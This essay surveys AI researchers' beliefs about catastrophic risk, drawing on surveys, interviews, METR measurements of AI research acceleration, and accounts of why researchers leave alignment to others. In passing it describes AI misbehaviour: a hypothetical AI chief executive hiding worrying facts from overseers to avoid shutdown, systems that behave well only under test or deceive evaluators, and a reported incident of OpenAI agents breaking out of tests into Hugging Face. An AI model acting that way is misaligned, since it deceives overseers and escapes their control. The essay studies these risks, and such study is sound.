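| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
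| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Some of these averages come from very few people. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, or about ten of the 111. But every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people. The industry averages are consistent with a group of fourteen, and the survey did not separate frontier labs from the rest of industry.

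With that caution, the table suggests that the cluster names are slightly misleading, because the groups seem to disagree more about whether AI can be controlled than about whether it will act like an agent. Safety researchers score only about 0.35 points higher than the other groups on self-preservation, but about 1.5 points lower on whether an off switch will always work. Many academics and engineers seem to accept that advanced systems will resist being switched off, but still expect to be able to switch them off. Safety researchers are also much more inclined to think that today's methods can produce AGI, so part of the apparent disagreement about danger is about timelines.

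The clusters are patterns in the answers, and individual researchers do not divide neatly between them. Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, because a person can believe that public talk of catastrophe goes beyond the evidence and that the people building the systems should still take precautions. The first cluster is also a partly circular explanation, because "catastrophic risks are overstated" is close to the opinion it is meant to explain.

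Some respondents who dismissed rogue AI were worried about other dangers. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that it comes from rogue AI. For this respondent, the real concern was slow damage to society, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another thought unethical corporations were the pressing danger. Both could look complacent in a survey that treats catastrophe mainly as loss of control.

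Field also tested whether reading an argument changes people's views. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages: Stuart Russell on alignment, the technologist Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected to extrapolating from trends, and one compared it to predicting from Moore's law that transistors would shrink below the smallest possible length.

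Field takes the lack of change as evidence of robust worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of a belief held for years. Still, the result makes it unlikely that one good essay would change most sceptics' minds.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whom Field quotes, has described two ways of thinking about AI risk that may explain why essays do so little to persuade researchers. Engineers start from the failures of existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no present system could realise. Engineers therefore find no data in arguments about superintelligence, and philosophers consider it irrelevant that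 today's chatbots are harmless. A demonstration on a current model would probably persuade an engineer more than a better essay would.

### Familiarity with safety ideas

About 21% of the AI experts Field surveyed said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. His most quoted result is the starker version in his abstract, that only 21% had heard of it. The alignment problem was better known; 47% knew it well or fairly well, and 33% were unfamiliar with it. 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

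Specialists often don't know each other's vocabulary. In the same survey, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, even though most of them did not know the term.

The respondents least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

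The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated is weak. It is −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers alone might produce most of it. Suppose seven of the 85 respondents are safety researchers who know the term well and agree that the risks are overstated about 1.7 points less than everyone else, roughly the gap in Field's averages. Suppose also that among everyone else, knowledge is unrelated to opinion. By a rough calculation using Field's overall spread of answers, the correlation in the whole sample would still be about −0.2.

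Concern could also cause learning. A student who reads about AI and joins a safety fellowship because she is frightened of it will learn what instrumental convergence means. Most of Field's safety researchers came from one such fellowship in Cambridge. The reading experiment is the only part of the survey that could separate cause from effect, and it found no clear effect. A better test would be to measure people's knowledge and concern, teach half of them the arguments over several weeks, and question everyone again a year later.

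Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains why many ordinary researchers have no firm opinion, but it does little to explain why informed people disagree, including the best-known sceptics. LeCun, for example, has debated instrumental convergence in public for years and rejects it.

### The workplace

Field and colleagues found a sharper divide between frontier labs and universities in their 25 interviews from August and September 2025. They spoke to seven current and four former frontier lab researchers, nine academics, and five people from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Most participants worried that faster AI research would make every other danger arrive sooner.

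Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, probably a much higher share than in the field as a whole. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It recruited eight through related workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. People who have written about a danger, or who are recommended for having thought deeply about it, are more likely than most to consider it important.

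The interviews are more useful for comparing the groups. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. One argued that a model that is really good at coding is most of the way to being good at machine learning research. Academics more often saw major obstacles. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected choosing to be harder to automate.

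There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One lab researcher criticised the idea of a sudden breakthrough and expected gradual, observable change. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of catastrophe, so the divide may be more about speed and feasibility than danger.

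The participants offered competing explanations. A former lab researcher credited first-hand experience, saying that people inside the labs remember what models could not do two years earlier and which confident objections turned out to be false. If this is the main cause, researchers should grow more convinced after they join a lab and stay convinced after they leave. The four former lab researchers had mixed views about the path, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but four people are too few to be conclusive.

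Other lab participants mentioned self-selection. Researchers who already believe that AI will soon do research have more reason to leave a university for a lab than those who doubt it. This would produce the same divide even if researchers learned nothing from working at a lab.

Sceptics pointed to financial incentives, since labs depend on investors and investors reward large promises. The interviews were anonymous, which removed much of the motive to advertise, and lab staff described serious dangers as well as rapid progress. But financial interests can also influence what people sincerely believe. An engineer whose shares are worth more if AGI is near may find the evidence for it more persuasive as a result, and an interview would not reveal this influence.

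Academic culture has the opposite effect. One professor said that failing to criticise looks like ignorance, and another academic said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This caution has some basis, since the field has a long history of broken promises. Participants at the labs, by contrast, reported regular discussions of the subject, which their leaders encouraged. An academic's silence is therefore weak evidence that they have considered and rejected the idea, just as confidence among lab employees is weak evidence that they reached their views independently.

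These causes probably operate together, and Field's team could not separate them because it interviewed each person only once. Interviewing the same researchers before and after they change jobs would help. If researchers who join labs were already more convinced than the colleagues they left, selection explains much of the difference. If they become convinced during their first year, the cause is either the evidence or the social pressure inside the lab.

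Evidence from outside the United States is thin, and a few conversations can't establish what researchers in China or Europe believe. A professor from China told the interviewers that people on the social network Weibo consider an intelligence explosion impossible or many years away, and that Chinese AI companies care more about profitable applications. He did not share this scepticism, and expected companies to remove humans from research by all means once humans became the bottleneck. Several participants with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and Britain, reported similar doubts and contrasted them with views in Silicon Valley. However, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the contrast may again be between people inside and outside the labs.

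### How the interviewees' expectations have held up

Enough time has passed to check some of the lab researchers' expectations. Several participants relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. One lab researcher planned on the horizon doubling every four months and thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. This implies a starting horizon of about an hour and a quarter, rising to about 15 hours by November 2026 and 40 hours in spring 2027.

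Progress has been somewhat faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours around January 2027.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. With an error of up to that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.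 The lab researcher was therefore right about the pace but may not have been too cautious about the level.

The obstacle that academics described also remains. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement and have no answer that a computer can check. However, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Judging existing ideas may be easier than coming up with good ones.

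Labs differ on how much AI speeds up their own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

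Outsiders cannot fully check that finding. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is easier to interpret but much narrower. Participants were randomly assigned a newer or an older Claude model and spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike most research, this task is easy to measure.

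Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in the same month that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. It credited the strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company may have changed quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely than the October report did.

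OpenAI's figures are equally open to interpretation. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each one predicts a fixed set of text, here taken from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. AI research assistants might have caused the faster decline, but so might larger training runs or better data, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

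Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew a sceptical conclusion from the labs' data on everyday work. He found that the task length projected from METR's trend was 33 times the length that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI, and 41 times the equivalent figure for Google. The exact multiples depend on how he converted one kind of measurement into another, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss as an artefact. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's report on Anthropic as a sign that fully recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away.

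All this weakens the idea that lab staff are more convinced simply because they can see the evidence. Two labs that could observe automated research closely described its effects differently, and METR's team remained unsure after weeks inside one of them. People close to the work have more facts, but they can still disagree about how to extrapolate from them.

The extrapolation depends heavily on diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe these with a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling in efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each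 doubling takes about 19% longer and progress slows, while if *r* is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time and progress keeps accelerating.

Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, with large uncertainty. If it stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. But other limits, such as computing power, could matter more. The little data available suggests that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and nobody outside the labs knows whether they do. Researchers who agree about everything that has happened so far can therefore have very different timelines if one thinks *r* is slightly below 1 and another thinks it is slightly above.

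### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will be transformative but reject much of the reasoning behind high estimates of catastrophic risk. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), "normal" means that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything. They object to treating it as a separate species that acts for itself. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must still turn it into products, and people and organisations must then learn to use them, which took decades for earlier technologies.

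The argument from slow adoption also applies to the alignment problem. A system can do great damage only if people give it power or it seizes some, and organisations rarely trust a tool with important decisions until it has worked well on lesser ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would therefore fail, and lose its users' trust, long before anyone put it in charge of anything vital. The usual objection is that a capable system might behave well while the stakes are low and differently later. Whether a researcher finds the argument reassuring depends largely on how much weight they give that possibility.

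The view that AI is a normal technology does not depend on AI remaining weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned supporters that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was a poor reason for agreeing with them. They also explained why a middle ground is hard to find between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a year. People who think society sets the pace of change will interpret a new model differently from those who think capability does.

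Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and say some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. They are equally critical of people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged. Faster drug discovery, for example, would achieve little while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

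A researcher who expects AI to be deployed slowly can have a short timeline and a low p(doom). AGI, defined by what models can do, might arrive in three years but take much longer to run hospitals, armies or power grids. That delay would give people time to notice failures and build defences. Naam's comparison supports this view, since even the companies that make the models get much less from them in daily work than benchmarks suggest.

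The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the labs, which do not need to wait for hospitals or regulators before using a new model on their own research. AI research is mostly digital, and much of it has clear measures of success, so it may be automated before almost any other work. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected labs to keep their best research models for internal use. OpenAI's agents were also in internal use when they broke out of their tests and into Hugging Face, before slow adoption could have caught the fault.

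Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and want to test it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, and they have begun giving agents long, messy research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Chan and colleagues point to an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. If agents begin to produce open-ended research that experts accept, the case for slow change inside the labs will be much weaker, but the case for slow change in hospitals and power grids will remain.

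Kapoor and his co-authors also see alignment as only one of many defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents whatever any single model does. A capabilities researcher who agrees with them could take AI's risks seriously and still conclude that most of the work to reduce those risks belongs outside the lab.

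## Why many researchers treat alignment as someone else's work

Many AI researchers accept at least part of the case for worrying about advanced AI but do not consider alignment their job. The most detailed evidence about their reasons comes from 97 interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, conducted in February and March 2022 and published as *Interviews*. Most of the interviewees were academics, and Gates spoke to them before ChatGPT was released. The interviews therefore show how researchers reasoned at the time, but they are only weak evidence about staff at frontier labs today.

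### The 2022 interviews

Gates drew 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Five more came through recommendations. About 68% worked only in universities and 22% only in industry, and 38 of the 97 were PhD students. Few of the people Gates emailed agreed to talk, and Gates thought those who did were unusually sociable, keen to help or interested in the fee.

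Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked people to imagine a system able to do any current job, including a chief executive's. Gates then presented them with two arguments.

Gates's alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems would "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. For example, a company might tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, and the system might pursue something slightly different.

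Gates argued from instrumental convergence that an AI would have a reason to avoid being shut down. In the example, an AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs human approval, and people want one-page memos, so it writes a memo that leaves out whatever might worry them.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both within an hour. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 51 called it invalid. Many interviewees were probably forming an opinion as they spoke, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment before.

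People who rejected the alignment argument often expected researchers to solve such problems as a normal part of developing AI, though Gates's team grouped varied answers under that heading. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, so an AI chief executive with slightly wrong goals might be no worse than a human one. Others expected testing to catch faults before release, thought designers would choose better goals, or said that alignment does not have to be perfect. Most of these objections assume that people will notice a fault while they can still correct it. That was possible with OpenAI's boat-racing program, but it is less certain with a system that behaves well only during tests.

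The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would not choose a goal that gives a system an incentive to avoid shutdown, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. The first objection doesn't answer the argument's central claim that almost any goal creates this incentive. Oversight is a better answer, but somebody has to show that it works on systems more capable than their overseers.

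### From belief to work

Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, three already worked on it, and most of the rest said no. The 24% probably overstates interest among researchers, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, to avoid frustrating them. If none of the people Gates didn't ask were interested, the share would be 13%.

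Most people who accepted the alignment argument still did not want to work on alignment. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who had called the argument valid said no to alignment research, as did 69% of those who hadn't. The similarity is partly misleading because the sceptics Gates chose to ask were probably the more receptive ones, but this does not affect the 68% figure for those who accepted the argument.

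Some researchers said that alignment was not their problem because their skills, interests and positions lay elsewhere. Some first wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Others felt that they were not at the forefront of AI and would be a poor fit, which was reasonable when few people outside the companies that built the largest models could examine how those models worked. Many assumed that leading companies, governments or society in general were already dealing with the problem or would do so in time.

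Almost all of the 13 people interested in alignment work said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or that they wanted a specific research question or some incentive to work on one. Gates came to believe that many interviewees thought they were being asked whether they had room for a project close to their existing research. Even a convincing general argument about superhuman machines doesn't give them such a project.

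Expecting AGI was close to a precondition for concern. About 75% of interviewees said at some point that AGI would happen, and those who thought it never would were more likely to reject both arguments. None of those skeptics expressed interest in alignment research, but Gates has recorded answers from only about five of them, so that result alone is weak evidence. However, many interviewees who expected AGI still rejected the arguments.

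Researchers were also less interested in alignment the later they expected AGI to arrive, and all three people already working on alignment expected it within 50 years. Among those who expected AGI at all, only 32% gave a date within 50 years, while 40% gave one 50 to 200 years away (some gave more than one answer). A researcher who expects AGI in 2150 can reasonably leave alignment to later generations. Far fewer can reason that way now, because the combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey reached a 50% chance by 2047.

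In July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (12 people) said it had led them to do something new at work. Eleven of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview replied, and none had taken any new action. Stated interest was evidently a poor guide to action, though this result could be chance, since eleven people with a 15% chance each of acting would all do nothing about one time in six.

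These results look much better than Field's, in which five minutes of reading barely changed people's opinions. An hour's conversation with a knowledgeable person may be more persuasive. However, Field compared ratings from before and after, while Gates asked people whether they had been affected, and some may have said yes out of politeness. Gates also had no comparison group, and did not ask in the follow-up what the new actions were, so reading one paper and changing one's field would both have counted.

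### What has changed since 2022

No later study appears to have asked a similar sample whether they would work on alignment, so later evidence covers only parts of the question. AI Impacts' 2023 survey found a similar gap between belief and work in a far larger sample. Most respondents thought the alignment problem was important, but not generally more valuable to work on than other problems.

Hostility to safety work does not seem to be why many researchers leave alignment to others. Only 17% of the experts Field surveyed agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Industry respondents disagreed with that statement slightly more strongly than safety researchers did, though both groups were tiny. In addition, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These results suggest that many researchers are glad somebody is doing safety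 work but see no reason to do it themselves.

The demand for examples from current systems is now easier to meet. In 2022 Gates had to use an invented example about a chief executive. By 2026 real incidents had occurred, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Researchers may still doubt that such incidents lead to catastrophe, but they can no longer say there is nothing to study.

Even some people close to the technology still assume that somebody else will step in. In seven of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews in 2025, researchers suggested that governments might intervene if a lab kept AI systems capable of AI research to itself. One scientist at a frontier lab predicted that "the FBI would raid them". The scientist was talking about secrecy, not alignment, and others in the study had less faith in outside control. Participants most often raised concerns about concentration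 of power and progress accelerating out of public view.

Some researchers also believe that they are already doing their share. Several of Gates's interviewees said they worked on safety but meant problems such as privacy or robustness in present systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, defends this broad meaning of "safety" and argues that it could draw more people into the field. That is probably true, but a researcher who counts an existing project as safety work has less reason to ask whether anyone is working on how to control much more capable systems.

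### How responsibility gets lost

Engineers also pass along responsibility for ordinary harms, which suggests the habit does not depend on how strange existential risk sounds. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open source projects. The engineers readily agreed that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always thought preventing it was a job for someone outside their team. Widder and Nafus call this pattern dislocated accountability.

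Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also leads engineers to see some matters as outside their responsibility.

The engineers' reasons varied with their distance from the finished product. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. He said he did not know how to stop the harm because "I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built translation demos expected the next engineer to know about bias and held the client ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users. Each position is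 plausible on its own, but together they leave no one responsible for preventing harm.

These engineers did care about harm. One struggled to answer when friends asked whether his work helped drones kill people. Another watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software might report a worker's rest as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Engineers could see harm once they stepped outside their role, but the role rarely required them to look for it, and one said that responsible AI was "not part of the work".

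Privacy and some kinds of bias were exceptions. Laws, company procedures and well-known scandals had turned them into definite tasks, and engineers took those tasks seriously even when they worked far from any user. Gates's 13 interested researchers similarly wanted a specific problem that fitted into their work. Both studies therefore suggest that well-defined alignment tasks would attract more capabilities researchers than appeals to conscience would.

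Developers also seem to take more responsibility for harm when they can picture who would be harmed. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study of developers in industry, the respondents wanted to prevent harm but passed the main responsibility to their users. The one working on healthcare took it more personally and felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. A pretraining engineer who worries about loss of control has no specific person to picture.

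Companies can reason the same way as individuals. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder gives the example of OpenAI, which disclaimed responsibility for the low pay of workers who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor employed them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes such arrangements as creating a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

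Widder and Nafus studied harms such as bias and misuse, mostly among people who supply parts of other organisations' products. A frontier lab does more of the work itself, so its staff have fewer outsiders to blame. But *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies the same problem within organisations, where several teams or levels of management can share responsibility until no one is answerable. A separate alignment team might have this effect, because pretraining staff could assume that it will correct whatever they produce, while the alignment team treats the pretrained model as a given. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from how components interact and stay hidden until somebody uses the whole system, so some risks might belong to neither team. Nobody has measured how often this happens at frontier labs.

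### The difficulty of foreseeing uses

Researchers working on basic methods also find it hard to predict what others will do with them. Widder and Nafus interviewed an academic who had found a new way to optimise machine learning models and described its possible applications as practically endless. He saw nothing to worry about beyond the general ways machine learning can be abused. He was right that he couldn't list the harmful uses, but a researcher doesn't need to predict any particular use to know that a method that improves every model also improves the harmful ones.

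Conferences have tried to make authors think about consequences by asking for statements on the wider impact of their papers. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) reviews studies of these statements. Authors often skipped the statement or wrote very little, and tended to describe benefits instead of risks. Those doing theoretical or foundational work struggled most to anticipate indirect effects, and many computer scientists said they lacked the training.

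Markus and his colleagues also examined more than 100,000 AI papers posted between 2014 and 2024, using a classifier to find passages about ethics or social problems. Only 8% of papers by teams made up only of computer scientists had a research question about such a problem, compared with 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. Yet the computer scientists' share of all such passages rose from 49% to 71% over the decade. They are leaving less of this work to other disciplines, although such work shows no clear upward trend as a share of AI research. The category is much wider than alignment, since it includes healthcare and misinformation.

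Researchers may pick up the habit of setting consequences aside as students. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) describes a data science assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. The instructions told students to delete unusual patients from the data. A discussion question then asked who those patients were, but students continued with the deletions because an automatic grader marked the result. The course had raised an ethical question but made it irrelevant to the grade. Credit for the final project depended on a leaderboard of model performance. The three writers are critics of the field analysing their own experience, so their account cannot show how common such teaching is.

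### The case for specialising

Researchers who leave alignment to others are not necessarily making a mistake. No one can work on every important problem, and a specialist in chip efficiency who moves to alignment gives up most of an expertise that took years to build. Hospitals likewise keep surgeons and pharmacists in separate roles, even though a wrong prescription can be dangerous.

Ines and Viktor are invented researchers. In a year, Ines can produce 10 units of capabilities research or 4 of alignment research, while Viktor can produce 3 units of either. If each spends the whole year on one kind of research, they can divide the work in four ways.

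| Who works on alignment | Capabilities produced | Alignment produced |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | 0 |
| Viktor | 10 | 3 |
| Ines | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

If 3 units of alignment are enough to make the systems safe, Ines should stay in capabilities research, even though she is better than Viktor at alignment. She gives up 2.5 units of capabilities for each unit of alignment she produces, while he gives up only one. If safety takes 6 units, the same division of labour leaves them 3 units short. Ines would then have to spend three quarters of her year on alignment, and the pair would produce only 2.5 units of capabilities. If safety takes more than 7 units, they cannot do enough in a year however they divide the work, and would have to wait or find help.

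The amount of alignment needed may also depend on how much capabilities work Ines does. Suppose every 2 units of capabilities require 1 of alignment. Her full year of capabilities work would then require 5 units of alignment, but Viktor still produces only 3. To meet the requirement, she would have to spend about 22% of her time on alignment, which gives 7.8 units of capabilities and a combined 3.9 of alignment. She would still be mainly a capabilities researcher, but she could no longer treat alignment as entirely Viktor's job.

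The case for specialising therefore depends on how much alignment work is needed, which nobody knows. In most occupations, people notice a shortage and respond to it. If a town has too few plumbers, pipes leak, prices rise and more people learn plumbing. A shortage of alignment work would prompt a similar response only if the resulting faults were visible early and hurt the companies responsible. Otherwise, someone has to estimate how much work is needed and assign people to do it. The interviewees who thought companies or governments were handling alignment were assuming that somebody already does this.

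Some researchers worry less about alignment because they expect it to be solved in the normal course of development. An assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. The spread of training on human preferences, which began as safety research, fits this expectation. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher first wrote as an internal document, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

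However, the same researcher does not think the problem is solved, as the title makes clear. Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice, and does much less to fix systems that deceive their evaluators or whose work nobody can check.

Another reason to stay out of alignment research is that it might be futile. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for closer scrutiny of the field's assumptions and of what else researchers could do with the same effort. If the claim in its title is right, Ines would waste her time by moving to alignment. But that would not be a good reason to continue with capabilities research, because building very capable systems is harder to justify if nobody can make them safe. She might do more good by working on defences against misuse or on regulation.

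### Whether newcomers would help

Even if alignment needs more people, untrained newcomers may add little. People skilled in machine learning do not necessarily know much about alignment, and most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with some of its central ideas. A newcomer might repeat old work, or propose a method whose flaws specialists already know. Teaching newcomers also takes time from the people who are best at the work. If a newcomer produces 1 unit of alignment work in his first year, but his supervisor produces 1 unit less because of the time spent training him, he adds nothing overall until his second year.

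Short timelines make alignment more urgent, but they also make changing careers to work on it less useful. Someone who expects AGI in two years would spend half the remaining time on a year of retraining, compared with a twentieth for someone who expects it in 20. People with short timelines therefore have more reason to choose tasks they can already do.

Capabilities researchers could do many alignment tasks without retraining, because the two fields overlap so much, and some have already moved successfully. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others, so newcomers from capabilities research could supply skills that alignment teams lack. They would probably contribute least, at first, to conceptual questions such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. As AI takes over more of the coding,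 these questions may make up a larger share of the remaining human work, and engineers who move later may find fewer tasks they can do without retraining.

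## Why researchers who expect serious danger keep building

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. In the same reply, he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed in his job.

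Coxon said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

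He also contrasted his two employers, writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

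On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that AI could have tremendous upsides, but that on the current path he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). He added that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

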